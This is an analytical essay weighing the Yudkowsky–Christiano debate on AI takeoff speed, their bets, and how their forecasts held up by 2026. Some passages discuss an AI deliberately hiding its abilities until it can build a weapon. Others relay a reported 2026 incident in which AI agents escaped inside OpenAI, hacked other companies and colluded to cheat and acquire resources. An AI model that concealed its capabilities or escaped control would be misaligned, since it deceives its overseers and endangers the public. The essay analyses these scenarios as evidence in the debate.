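Christiano answers that evolution wasn't trying to make chimpanzees useful. To illustrate this, Alexander imagines a company that designs brilliant products for years but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally does, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. A company that had been trying to make money would never have missed such an easy gain. Christiano adds that humans are still much better than chimpanzees at the tasks evolution did shape chimpanzees for, but the gap is far smaller.

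Yudkowsky replies that evolution didn't select humans for nuclear engineering either. It selected them for things like chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans, and the resulting brains could also build a nuclear plant. So a fairly small number of genetic changes made humans capable in a great many fields at once. In his view, Christiano has explained why AI *might* develop differently but hasn't shown that it will. AI researchers could find a similarly general design before weaker systems have had time to double the economy. He grants that the path should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for generality, and that GPT-3 was already broad, though shallow.

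This exchange persuaded Alexander not to put much weight on the analogy. *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, a critique of Christiano's answer, reports only a small update towards very fast takeoff. That seems about right, because although the human brain proves that a very general design exists, a fast takeoff also requires companies to find little of economic value on the way to it. Language models have made this harder to believe, since they became useful across many fields without a runaway increase in their abilities.

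Yudkowsky's other examples are inventions that went suddenly from not working to working. An hour before the first nuclear reactor became self-sustaining, its pile of uranium was almost self-sustaining, but none of the earlier piles had produced almost as much power. The Wright brothers had prototypes before their aeroplane, but none that flew 80% slower.

Christiano focuses on how useful the first working version of a technology is. If people build it while it's still too weak to have much effect, they can then improve it step by step, and its value rises gradually. The Wright Flyer fits this pattern. Its longest flight in 1903 lasted less than a minute, and commercial air travel was more than a decade away. The atomic bomb doesn't fit, because the first bombs could already destroy cities.

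Christiano also expects big jumps mostly in fields where few people have been trying. He says AlphaGo pulled so far ahead because a large lab had entered a field where individual programmers had set the standard. He expects investors to have put trillions of dollars into AI by the time it can transform the world, leaving few easy gains for one team to find. Yudkowsky doubts that the money will be going to quite the right place. He points out that the Wright brothers weren't at the centre of spending on transport, and thinks the AI that ends the world might be a strange prototype outside the mainstream of a huge industry. He can imagine it coming from the heavily funded mainstream instead, but thinks this would be less like the history of technology he knows.

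### How output could stay flat until the end

Yudkowsky gives two reasons why world output might not rise smoothly even if AI's abilities do. The more familiar one is regulation. He says scientists can already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the delay is bureaucratic, so designing one in an hour would save little time. Similarly, the company whose AI kills everyone might already have software good enough for a true self-driving car, with regulatory approval still a few years away.

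Christiano answered by listing things that people could still make more of, including factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and power lines. He thought some places would refuse to build them, but that the whole world was unlikely to refuse.

The other reason is that AI might hide what it can do. An AI has good reason to behave until it can conceal its intentions completely, because its operators would probably catch it if it could conceal only 95% of them. Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and which needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon capable of destroying humanity. Its best strategy is to pretend to be less intelligent than it is for a year. During that year the economy would grow more slowly than the AI's real abilities allowed, and by the end of it the AI could build the weapon.

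Even if these two arguments hold, fast growth could still count against Yudkowsky's view. Christiano suggested 10% world growth in a single year before doom as a test, and called it very likely. Yudkowsky said that it seemed hard to reach. His model didn't forbid it, he said, but if AI had clearly caused such growth, it would sound much more like Christiano's view coming true.

Ordinary growth is hard to interpret because it could mean that AI is weak, that regulators are holding it back, or that it is hiding its strength. You can check for regulatory delays by looking for finished products awaiting approval. Successful concealment is much harder to check for, because an AI that hides an ability well looks just like an AI that lacks it. Yudkowsky may be right that an AI could hide its strength, but he can't count ordinary growth as evidence that one is doing so.

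Forecasters on the website Metaculus still sided with Christiano after the debate, giving his criterion a 69% chance of coming true, about four points lower than before.

### A bet on 10% growth

Christiano later turned his view into an offer. He gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. Both men would have to find the accounting plausible, and both would have to feel that the growth came from automation and not from something like recovery after a pandemic. (He and Yudkowsky were looking for other things to bet on as well.)

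At 10% growth a year, world output would rise by about 46% in four years and double in a little over seven. That is well short of a four-year doubling, so the bet is about the early part of a slow takeoff.

The test would favour Christiano more strongly if the event happened than it would favour Yudkowsky if it didn't. Suppose, for illustration, that Yudkowsky gave the event a 5% chance, against Christiano's 25%. If it happened, the likelihood ratio would be 5 to 1 in Christiano's favour. If it didn't, the ratio would be only about 1.3 to 1 (95 to 75) in Yudkowsky's favour, because Christiano also thought it would probably not happen by 2045.

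The harder problem is paying Yudkowsky if he wins. He expects ordinary growth followed by the end of the world, and he couldn't collect after that. Christiano proposed paying him once it became clear that four years of fast growth no longer had time to happen, for example if growth jumped to 50% in one year after being below 10% the year before. He admitted that this was unsatisfying and the conditions somewhat arbitrary. Removing the 2045 deadline would have raised Christiano's probability but made it even harder for Yudkowsky to win before the world ended.

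### World growth and AI money in 2026

World growth is nowhere near any of these thresholds. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, expects 3.2% in 2026 and 3.3% in both 2027 and 2028, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). The International Monetary Fund's October forecast for 2026 was 3.1%, down from 3.5% in 2025, as Hou Xintong (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. If the OECD is right about 2027 and 2028, a four-year doubling that finished in 2030 would need growth of about 37% in both 2029 and 2030. Christiano's test is therefore unlikely to come due this decade.

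The OECD thinks AI could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if people use it more widely and intensively. Even if world growth rose by the full 0.6 points, output would take about 18 years to double. Fewer than 10% of people use AI every day, and most firms that have adopted it haven't reorganised their work around it. Yudkowsky predicted slow adoption, but habit and organisation seem to be holding AI back as well as regulation.

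Hou reports that the IMF sees spending on AI and its infrastructure as a boost to demand, and that it is not yet clear whether higher productivity will follow. Growth that comes from building data centres is not yet the growth from automation that Christiano wanted to bet on.

Revenue and investment should move earlier than world output. In 2023 one defender of slow takeoff tried to turn AI revenue into a likelihood ratio. Suppose believers in fast takeoff expect general-purpose AI to earn between $10 million and $10 trillion a year just before takeoff, and spread their probability evenly over those six factors of ten. Revenue of $100 billion is four factors of ten up that range, so the chance of getting that far before takeoff is one in three under fast takeoff. Under slow takeoff it is almost certain, so reaching $100 billion favours slow takeoff by 3 to 1. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI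 wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, counted $100 billion in combined annualised revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026.

A critic of the calculation replied that fast takeoff doesn't imply any particular revenue for today's AI, just as you can't derive the half-life of tritium from the conservation of energy. This is a fair objection to the figure of 3 to 1, since nobody who expects a fast takeoff had stated the distribution behind it. But anyone who expects the world to look ordinary until the end has to expect AI revenue to stay below some level, and each tenfold increase brings revenue closer to that level.

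Investment is more awkward for Yudkowsky. In 2021 Christiano described a world in which trillions of dollars went into AI before takeoff, largely in the hope of future profits, and Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to company figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Tom's Hardware put their 2025 total at about $410 billion. Not all of this is for AI, and it isn't yet trillions a year, but spending has moved a long way towards the world Christiano described.

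Flat growth figures don't count against Christiano yet either, because a slow takeoff could already be under way in 2026 with little effect on them. AI revenue of $100 billion is about 0.1% of world output, though revenue may understate what AI contributes, since competition can keep a company's earnings far below the value its customers get, as Yudkowsky pointed out. If AI's output started at 0.1% and tripled every year, as in the simple model, it would add less than one percentage point to annual growth until the middle of 2028, but about 15 points in the year to mid-2031.

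## What Yudkowsky and Christiano would and would not bet on in 2021

World economic growth is unlikely to settle the debate this decade, and in the autumn of 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky were already looking for something that would separate their views sooner. They talked over several days on Discord, joined by Ajeya Cotra and a few others, and MIRI published the logs. Christiano offered to let Yudkowsky choose almost any topic in AI, science or technology to bet on, and suggested topics such as benchmark scores, the economic value of language models and coding tools, robotics, wages, and what other people would be saying about AI in five years.

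Very little came of the offer. Both men put probabilities on the same dated event only once, and that event was an AI winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But they also made many looser predictions, and five years later you can check quite a few.

### Why they struggled to find a bet

Both men would have forecast the next few years by extending existing trends. If Christiano had predicted that computer chips would stay on trend for three more years, Yudkowsky would have made the same prediction.

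Their real disagreement was about how fast AI would go from below human level to far above it. Cotra asked how likely they thought it was that this would take two hours, two years, or something in between. Christiano ruled out two hours because he thought an AI that could do it in two years would come years before one that could do it in two hours. Yudkowsky agreed that the slower AI would come first, but not that it would come more than two years earlier, and no benchmark result from 2022 could have settled that disagreement.

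Yudkowsky generally expected that, in the years before the end, trends in any one technology would often break down, while scores on popular benchmarks would stay on trend but stop measuring the ability people care about. He also expected a new method to push some trend sharply upwards now and then, but he couldn't say which one would be next.

The obvious bet was therefore on a group of trends, and Cotra suggested counting how many broke upwards within two or three years. Yudkowsky worried about what would count as a break. He also feared that Christiano would look up how often trends had broken in the past and predict the same rate, as Yudkowsky would have done himself.

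Their other candidates ran into similar trouble:

| Candidate | What they said | Why it didn't become a bet |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on one AI model or project | Yudkowsky: above $50 billion looks slightly more like Christiano's world, and Christiano's view predicts $10 trillion perhaps 20 times more strongly. Christiano: $100 billion on one model is only a slightly high guess | It had no deadline, so only Christiano could win |
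| Pay of ordinary, fairly good programmers | Yudkowsky: $20 million a year would be a great victory for Christiano | It had no deadline either |
| Revenue from coding tools | Christiano: less than $10 million a year at first, then doubling every year. Yudkowsky: might bet on anything else happening | They never agreed on terms |
| One clever idea that helps more than four times as much computing power | Christiano: surprising, and more so as the field grows. Yudkowsky: expects more of these | Companies rarely publish the figures needed to judge it |
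| A machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers | Christiano: about a one-in-three chance before world growth stays at 7% a year. Yudkowsky: 40% to 65% before the world ends | Neither man thought it was central to his view |
| AI passing a demanding Turing test, in which skilled judges try to tell it from a person | Yudkowsky: not before the end. Christiano: not before world output doubles in four years | Neither expected it early enough to help |
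| Time AI takes to go from weak to top human ability at a task | Yudkowsky: it will keep shrinking. Christiano: years, not decades | Both could extend the same trend |

Yudkowsky pointed out that he had named several events that would count against him and asked Christiano to do the same. Christiano said he would worry if AI could fully replace programmers but total investment in improving it was still small. He would also worry if AI looked very capable but added little value, or if "stack more layers" (making the same kind of network bigger) stopped working and a clever idea then produced dramatic results.

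### Predicting the end without the path

Yudkowsky admitted that he didn't know much about the period before the end. He compared AI's progress to a climb through the atmosphere, and was more confident about what happens once it rises above the turbulence. Until then, he thought, a lot depends on which prototypes people happen to build and what regulators allow.

It can be reasonable to predict an outcome without predicting the steps. You can be sure that a chess grandmaster will beat you without knowing which moves they will play. But that confidence comes from a long record of earlier games, and there is no such record for AI takeoff.

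The defence also misses the question at issue. Cotra pointed out that Christiano expected AI to have an enormous impact and eventually to make leaps in ability within a day. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much would happen before then. A view about takeoff speed is a view about the path, so someone who says that only the end is predictable has little basis for holding one confidently.

Yudkowsky's complaint about hindsight is stronger. He said that if the world ended and anyone survived, somebody would fit a curve to the last few years and say that everything had been on trend.

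His example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that a humanlike computer would need to perform ten trillion operations a second. Moravec expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Yudkowsky thought the hardware forecast was excellent. But he had understood the book to imply human-level AI by about 2010, which didn't happen, and he accused later readers of switching to the second date to make Moravec look right. Christiano thought the book had meant about 2030, which would make Moravec one of the best forecasters of his time, though he granted that it made little sense to tie the arrival of AI to the price of a personal computer. Because the forecast can be read as giving either date, it is hard to prove wrong.

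Go was a better example for Christiano, because his trend line dated from before AlphaGo. He first guessed that DeepMind's programs had put Go about five or six years ahead of schedule. But programs had been gaining about 200 rating points a year, and DeepMind's best was about 3,200 points above the leading program of 2012, which amounts to 16 years of progress in roughly five. After allowing for better hardware and rating inflation, he settled on about ten years ahead, the threshold at which AI Impacts calls a jump a moderate discontinuity. A trend line drawn in advance can therefore reveal a jump, and Christiano reported this one even though it counted against his view.

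*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk from MIRI, still uses Go to argue that AI passes through the human range quickly. By its account, AI went within a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. But how quickly AI crosses the human range depends heavily on which humans you start with. Professionals occupy a narrow band at the top of the game, and Christiano noted that in both chess and Go, computers took decades to get from strong amateur to best in the world.

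### Who gets credit for an ordinary year

Christiano was annoyed that Yudkowsky kept saying reality surprised people like Christiano. He said that if their methods gave the same answers about everything before the end, neither could have a better track record than the other. He is right, but by the same reasoning he gets no credit for an ordinary year that Yudkowsky also expected.

Yudkowsky thought Christiano should be the one to make bold predictions, because only Christiano believed the world was so orderly. Cotra disagreed. She said Yudkowsky was more confident than Christiano that powerful AI would come soon, and that this should make his forecasts differ from ordinary ones at some point before the end.

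Christiano didn't expect any one event to refute either view. He said he constantly saw apparent evidence for Yudkowsky's view, such as papers reporting surprisingly large gains, but saw more evidence against it. He found one such paper during the conversation. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, seemed to report an improvement equivalent to using about 100 times as much computing power for translating English into German, and about 10 times as much for French. Christiano said this surprised him and counted against his view.

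He suggested judging such surprises in batches. Suppose Yudkowsky gives each of five possible surprises a 20% chance and Christiano gives each 5%. If the five are independent and none happens, the likelihood ratio is about 2.4 to 1 in Christiano's favour. If exactly one happens, it is about 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour, and if two happen, it is nearly 10 to 1. A single spectacular result should therefore shift an onlooker's view only modestly, while two out of five would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view. This test requires a list of the five surprises written in advance, which the two never produced.

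### The predictions in late 2026

**Spending.** Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2024 that some models then in training cost about a billion dollars. Developers seldom publish these costs, so it's hard to tell how close anyone has come to spending $50 billion on a single model. If you count a company's whole building programme, spending is far past that threshold. According to Fortune, Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026 and Alphabet up to $205 billion, though not all of it is for AI. Yudkowsky had said he would start to be surprised if AGI ever attracted more investment than a single advanced chip factory, which costs tens of billions. This favours Christiano, but only slightly, because Yudkowsky also said he could imagine headlines about such spending years before the end.

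Christiano also made a more demanding forecast, that computer hardware and software, including the research and manufacturing behind them, would make up 10–20% of the economy by the time AI took over the work of improving AI. The four biggest American investors plan capital spending for 2026 that totals well under 1% of world output, which suggests the share is still far below 10%, though the two measures differ. If AI companies fully automate their research in the next few years, this forecast could fail badly.

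Christiano said it would be crazy for someone to spend $1 billion and then earn $100 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together have reached $100 billion in annualised revenue, but they spent far more than $1 billion to get there. OpenAI alone announced a funding round of up to $40 billion in 2025.

ChatGPT came closest to a product that appeared from nowhere. OpenAI launched it in November 2022, and about a year later the company's revenue was running at more than $1 billion a year. Christiano had allowed for this, saying he wouldn't be very surprised if people spent $1 billion a year developing something and its profits then jumped from nothing to a similar amount. So far, AI revenue has fit his expectations better than the view that small projects could produce giant windfalls.

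**Coding tools.** Christiano expected poor coding assistants, then slightly less poor ones, and a large effect on the speed of programming well before the end. That is roughly what happened, but much faster than his figures implied. His guess was about Codex, the OpenAI model behind GitHub's Copilot assistant. Revenue of $10 million in 2021, doubling every year, would have reached $160 million in 2025. In December 2025 Anthropic announced that its tool Claude Code had reached $1 billion in annualised revenue six months after its general release. By September 2026, according to an Infobae report on the company's securities filing, Claude was writing over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions.

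Yudkowsky would probably have won a bet on "anything else". He had also picked coding as a lightly regulated field where income might jump. But he said he'd have no right to be very surprised if coding tools stagnated for five years, or if they leapt ahead in two, so he deserves a little credit for choosing the field but none for the size of the jump. The boom also shows that one of Christiano's warning signs hasn't appeared, because AI is taking over a large share of programming and investment in improving it is enormous.

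In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude (Understanding AI, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. World growth was a little over 3%, so the proof came well before sustained growth of 7%.

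Christiano had given this about a one-in-three chance. Yudkowsky never gave a figure for exactly the same event, but he doubted that fast growth would come before the end of the world. His probability should therefore be close to the one he gave for a proof before the end, which was about 65% if AI took a long time and 40% if the end came within about five years. That makes the likelihood ratio between 1.2 and 2 to 1 in his favour. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely should now give Yudkowsky's a probability of between 55% and 66%.

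The change is small for such an astonishing achievement because Christiano said at the time that a proof wouldn't surprise him much. He had no firm idea where formal mathematics fell among the useful things AI might learn to do. Yudkowsky had also warned that the problem might turn out to suit existing methods unusually well. The proof still supports Yudkowsky's general point that AI can do extraordinary intellectual work while the economy looks much the same.

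Yudkowsky doubted that bigger networks alone would lead to AGI, and expected it to take at least one more big insight, perhaps two to four. Christiano thought GPT-3 wasn't missing any special core of generality. It often didn't understand what was going on, but he thought a larger network, perhaps with a different training objective, would be enough to fix that.

The best candidate for a big insight since then is the reasoning model. OpenAI released its first, o1, in September 2024, after using reinforcement learning to train a language model to work through problems at length before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on a hard American school mathematics contest with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o. On that kind of task, the idea was probably worth more than four times the computing power, as Yudkowsky expected, although o1 also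 uses more computing power for each answer, which makes a clean comparison difficult. But the change was largely to the training objective, which Christiano had mentioned, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later, so the jump didn't leave one company far ahead of everyone else.

Yudkowsky also guessed that "GPT-6 or its kin" might convince someone in conversation that it was as smart as a person, but more by fooling people than by being smart. That guess has aged poorly. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, and the model got the right final answer to 49 of them, which it couldn't have done by bluffing.

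Yudkowsky's test was about ordinary programmers, who earn nowhere near $20 million a year. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered packages worth $100 million or more, but only to a few star AI researchers. AI that writes most of the code could as easily lower programmers' pay as raise it.

Christiano's clearest miss was his prediction that Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, wouldn't be able to keep charging so far above cost. Its gross margin instead rose from about 65% to over 70% in the next four years, and in October 2025 it became the first company worth $5 trillion. The prediction had little to do with takeoff, but he based it on the idea that competitors quickly catch up with a company that has a large lead in a valuable market. His case for a slow takeoff relies on similar reasoning, so the miss should make people slightly less confident in that case.

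### Yudkowsky and Soares a year after their book

In September 2026, Yudkowsky, Soares (under the username So8res) and Sabien marked the first anniversary of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with a post of the same name about what had happened since. They note that AI agents became able to automate software tasks that take hours, and that Anthropic "stumbled upon" hacking ability on the level of a nation state in its Mythos model. Anthropic responded with Project Glasswing, an attempt to head off a cybersecurity crisis.

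The review's most alarming examples come from the summer of 2026. By its account, AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. OpenAI disclosed part of this at the end of July, and in August the incidents turned out to be much worse than the first announcements had implied.

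These events support the warning that companies can't reliably control what they build. They fit less well with Yudkowsky's 2021 argument that an AI would behave until it could hide its intentions completely. The agents of 2026 misbehaved before they could do that, and people caught them. Yudkowsky had allowed for weaker systems that only partly understood their situation, and these agents may belong in that group. Even so, people got a visible warning from AI well short of superintelligence, as defenders of slow takeoff had predicted.

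Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) attack the book as an unfalsifiable story of doom. They founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and say critics tell them their work will destroy the world. They chose the book because they think it is the closest thing to a standard statement of the case for doom.

The book's main claim is falsifiable, because its title would be wrong if somebody built a superintelligence with today's methods and everyone lived. In 2021, Yudkowsky also named earlier signs that would count against his view of takeoff, including fast growth and huge investment. But the decisive test of the main claim would come too late for anyone to act on the result, which is a real weakness in a case for acting now.

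Soares now thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, according to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade*. (A 401(k) is an American retirement account.) If people are still here in late 2036, that will favour anyone who thought extinction unlikely over Soares by about 2 to 1 or more. It will be weaker evidence about takeoff speed, since a slow takeoff could also end in disaster within ten years, and a fast one might not have started by then.

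## The bet on a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad

The only dated event to which both men assigned probabilities was an AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. Contestants attempt six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours on separate days. About 8% of contestants win gold, according to Google DeepMind (2025).

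Christiano, who had been to the olympiad himself in 2008, at first put the chance of an AI winning gold in 2024 at about 1%, and the chance of one doing so by the end of 2025 below 4%. Then he went through the ten contests from 2011 to 2020 and imagined how a very good automated theorem prover would do on each. Gold looked unlikely in four of those years, tough but possible in another four, and plausible in two. He settled on 8%, since four solved problems are enough for gold in some years and an AI would get several tries.

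Yudkowsky spent less time on his estimate. When someone told him that Metaculus's forecast for an AI gold by 2025 was about 8%, he said his own probability was at least double that.

### The terms

Christiano wrote up the terms of the bet, which involved no money, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022. The bet was on whether an AI would win gold at the olympiad in any year from 2022 to 2025. The AI had to be built before that year's contest and keep to the time limits of the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing contest for AI systems. They dropped the Grand Challenge's requirement that developers release their AI publicly, which neither man cared about. Christiano put the probability of a win below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%.

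Christiano also gave a forecast of less than 4% that an AI would solve the single hardest problem under the same conditions. To avoid arguments afterwards, he defined the hardest problem as normally problem 6, but as problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 3 was combinatorics and problem 6 was algebra. Yudkowsky never gave a figure for this forecast.

Readers soon questioned the second forecast. One pointed out that the olympiad committee picks problems that are hard for people, and that some of those are easy for machines. Christiano agreed, and guessed there was perhaps a 10% chance that one of the four contests would have a machine-friendly inequality as its hardest problem, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would solve it. That possibility alone has a 5% chance, which is already higher than his forecast of 4%.

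Another reader, who had helped judge a similar contest in Romania, thought the gap between the two forecasts was too small. They argued that an AI could win gold by grinding through the geometry and the more mechanical algebra and number theory while still being far from able to solve a hard combinatorics problem. This is close to what happened.

### One bit of credit

Yudkowsky gave an AI winning gold a probability of 16%, twice Christiano's 8%, so a win would favour Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1. Christiano called this one "bit" of credit, since a bit is a factor of two. If no AI won, the ratio would be 92% to 84% in Christiano's favour, which is about 1.1 to 1, or roughly an eighth of a bit. An onlooker who began with even odds would put 67% on Yudkowsky being right after a gold, but only 52% on Christiano after four years without one.

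The bet was this lopsided because both men expected no gold. Christiano suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than a factor of two if he won, so he asked him beforehand to name a higher probability, which would also make Yudkowsky lose more if he was wrong. Yudkowsky didn't, and Christiano treated his figure as exactly 16%.

One reader thought even a factor of two was far too much, and would have updated by about 1.05 to 1 for a gold and 1.005 to 1 for a failure. Neither man had spent much effort on the question, and a gold in 2022 would have been stronger evidence than a gold in 2025. Christiano replied that 2 to 1 is what you get if you treat the two men as competing forecasters and reweight them by their results. But he accepted that people really want to know whose picture of AI is right, and that the bet mostly compared a few hours of thought by each man. He moved the advice about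 reweighting to a footnote and said it would be reasonable not to update very much.

Christiano later urged caution for another reason, because Yudkowsky had picked the topic where they disagreed most. When you search dozens of forecasts for the biggest disagreement, you tend to find one where somebody made a mistake. Christiano thought he had overestimated the difficulty of olympiad problems because he knew the field from the inside. A mistake like that is weak evidence against his views on the world economy. So 2 to 1 is best read as an upper limit on the strength of the evidence from a gold medal.

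### What Christiano said he would conclude

Christiano also stated how a gold would change his larger views, which hardly anyone else in this debate has done as plainly. He said he might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, because a gold would suggest that takeoff depends more on social facts and engineering effort than on slow, smooth scaling of models. He said he might also raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, where transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

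To move from 30% to 50%, he must have thought a gold was about 2.3 times as likely if the world was heading for a hard takeoff as if it wasn't. Since he gave a gold an 8% chance overall, this implies a chance of about 13% if a hard takeoff was coming and 6% if not. Four years without a gold should therefore have lowered his 30% to about 28%. The change in his timelines corresponds to a ratio of exactly 2 to 1.

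Christiano also described the limits of what a gold would tell him. It wouldn't settle anything deep about intelligence, because he and Yudkowsky were hopeful about similar methods for proving theorems. There was almost no trend to extrapolate. And few people had worked on machine proofs, so a jump there wouldn't contradict his view that progress is smooth in crowded fields. If an AI won gold in only some of the years and couldn't solve the hardest problems, his views would shift in the same direction, but by less. He gave no figures for that case, which is the one that occurred. A silver or bronze wouldn't change his views at all.

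### Silver in 2024, gold in 2025

Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) announced in July 2024 that the company's systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together solved four of the six problems. They scored 28 points, and Quach (2024) reported in *Google DeepMind AI system reaches milestone in global math contest* that gold required 29. The missing point didn't affect the bet, because the systems had also exceeded the time limit. According to DeepMind, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, they solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days on the others.

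People had first translated the problems into a formal language in which a computer can check proofs. Some readers suspected cheating because the formal version of problem 6 contained the answer. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who helped assess the solutions, explained that AlphaProof had generated several hundred guesses at the answer, ruled most out by finding counterexamples, and then worked on a short list.

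A year later two companies reached gold within days of each other:

| | DeepMind, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | An advanced version of Gemini Deep Think | An experimental reasoning model |
| Score out of 42 | 28 (gold was 29) | 35 (gold was 35) | 35 (gold was 35) |
| Problems missed | 3 and 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Language | Formal, translated by hand | Ordinary | Ordinary |
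| Time | Up to three days for a problem | 4.5 hours a day | 4.5 hours a day |
| Graders | Mathematicians engaged by DeepMind | The olympiad's own coordinators | Three former medallists |

OpenAI said in a statement, reproduced in *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* (2025), that its model had no tools or internet access. OpenAI also said it had done very little work aimed at the olympiad. Google had given its model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints.

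The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing AI systems' Olympiad results with each other or with students' scores. In remarks that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), Tao imagines a team leader who gives the students extra days, lets them work together, hands in only their best answers, or quietly withdraws the team if they do badly. He says a team that might not reliably win bronze under the usual rules could win gold this way. He declined to comment on any result whose methods the company hadn't disclosed beforehand.

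### Who won

Christiano had addressed most of Tao's worries before the contest. In a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, he set out how he would judge the result. An AI could write many candidate proofs, as long as it chose which one to submit without help. It couldn't collect partial credit or run past 4.5 hours a day. Nobody could adjust it after seeing the problems, or try a hundred systems and report the best. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, and would give the company the benefit of the doubt if it attempted the problems within a week of the contest.

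Yudkowsky won the bet on gold, because OpenAI's and Google's results both met its terms. Five perfect answers make 35 points, exactly the gold threshold, so neither system needed partial credit. The students sat the contest on 15 and 16 July, and OpenAI announced its score on 19 July and Google on 21 July. The president of the olympiad confirmed Google's score, so the outcome doesn't depend on the graders OpenAI chose.

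Christiano was right about the hardest problem. In 2025 problem 6 was combinatorics, so it counted as the hardest under his rule, and no AI solved it. In 2024 AlphaProof had solved problem 6, which almost none of the students could do. But the rule selected problem 3 that year, because problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, and AlphaProof didn't solve problem 3. Christiano gets almost no credit for being right, because even if Yudkowsky had put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 12%, the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome would have been 96% and 88%, a ratio of less than 1.1 to 1.

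Mowshowitz thought the outcome wasn't clear cut, since Christiano had mostly doubted that an AI could solve the hardest problem. Christiano's reasoning did focus on that problem, but he had published a separate probability for gold, and he didn't try to get out of it. The market would resolve to yes if either bettor acknowledged a success. It stood at 45% shortly before the contest and rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement. It then resolved to yes, with Christiano's confirmation.

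Before the contest, Christiano had already conceded that public progress in AI mathematics over the previous four years was near the 90th percentile of what he expected. He also thought his final figure was too low because he had wanted to stay consistent with his first, much more extreme guesses. He had mostly worried that a traditional theorem prover would get lucky in an easy year. He had thought it very unlikely that a language model could do hard combinatorics, and the 2025 contest supported that view.

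### A jump or a climb?

An AI winning gold earlier than expected is evidence for shorter timelines. It is evidence for a fast takeoff only if the ability arrived abruptly, or if the win shows that some neglected idea can suddenly make AI much more capable.

The best case for steady improvement comes from *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. It uses difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. The five problems that AIs solved in 2025 were rated between 5 and 25. Problem 6 was rated 50, a level that only two other olympiad problems had reached since 2000. But AlphaProof had already solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, and Gemini Deep Think had solved one rated 30 from an American contest in May. So the hardest problem solved by an AI was no harder in 2025 than in 2024. With a more typical set of problems, the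 same models might have missed gold.

Epoch AI thinks the models improved mainly in reliability. They could submit only one proof per problem, and they wrote five without a logical gap, in a form that a computer could not check. Greater reliability matters well beyond mathematics, but the improvement was incremental.

TheBayesian (2025) argues in *TheBayesian's Shortform* that Google's gold was not very surprising, because the systems of 2024 might have won gold on the easier problems of 2025. TheBayesian found it much more surprising that a general language model could win gold, as OpenAI described.

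This second fact supports Yudkowsky better. According to OpenAI's Noam Brown, a small team pursued a research idea that few people believed in, and the result surprised many of the company's researchers. This sounds like the clever insight that Yudkowsky expects to break trends. But Google got the same score on the same five problems with a somewhat different approach, and so did Harmonic, a smaller company, with formal proofs. If one insight had opened up a large lead, three companies probably wouldn't have gotten the same score in the same month.

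Christiano also guessed in 2021 that if an AI won gold, it would have only about a 20% chance of solving all six problems, and that Yudkowsky, who expects AI to pass the human level quickly, would say 50% or more. This comparison bears on abruptness more directly than the bet did. Yudkowsky never confirmed the figure, but if he had said 50%, the AIs' failure on problem 6 would have favoured Christiano by 80 to 50. Combined with the 2 to 1 in Yudkowsky's favour from the gold, that would leave Yudkowsky ahead by only 1.25 to 1.

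The medal does support another of Yudkowsky's claims. He had asked Christiano how many years of warning he expected to get, and suggested that nobody can reliably say "not yet" more than about two years ahead. In July 2021, forecasters' median date for an AI gold was 2043. A year later it was 2029, in July 2023 it was 2028, and in July 2024, when AI was close to a silver, it was still 2026. Two years before the event, the typical forecaster thought it was five years off. Christiano had said in advance that one thing he would learn from losing was that the future is harder to predict than he thought.

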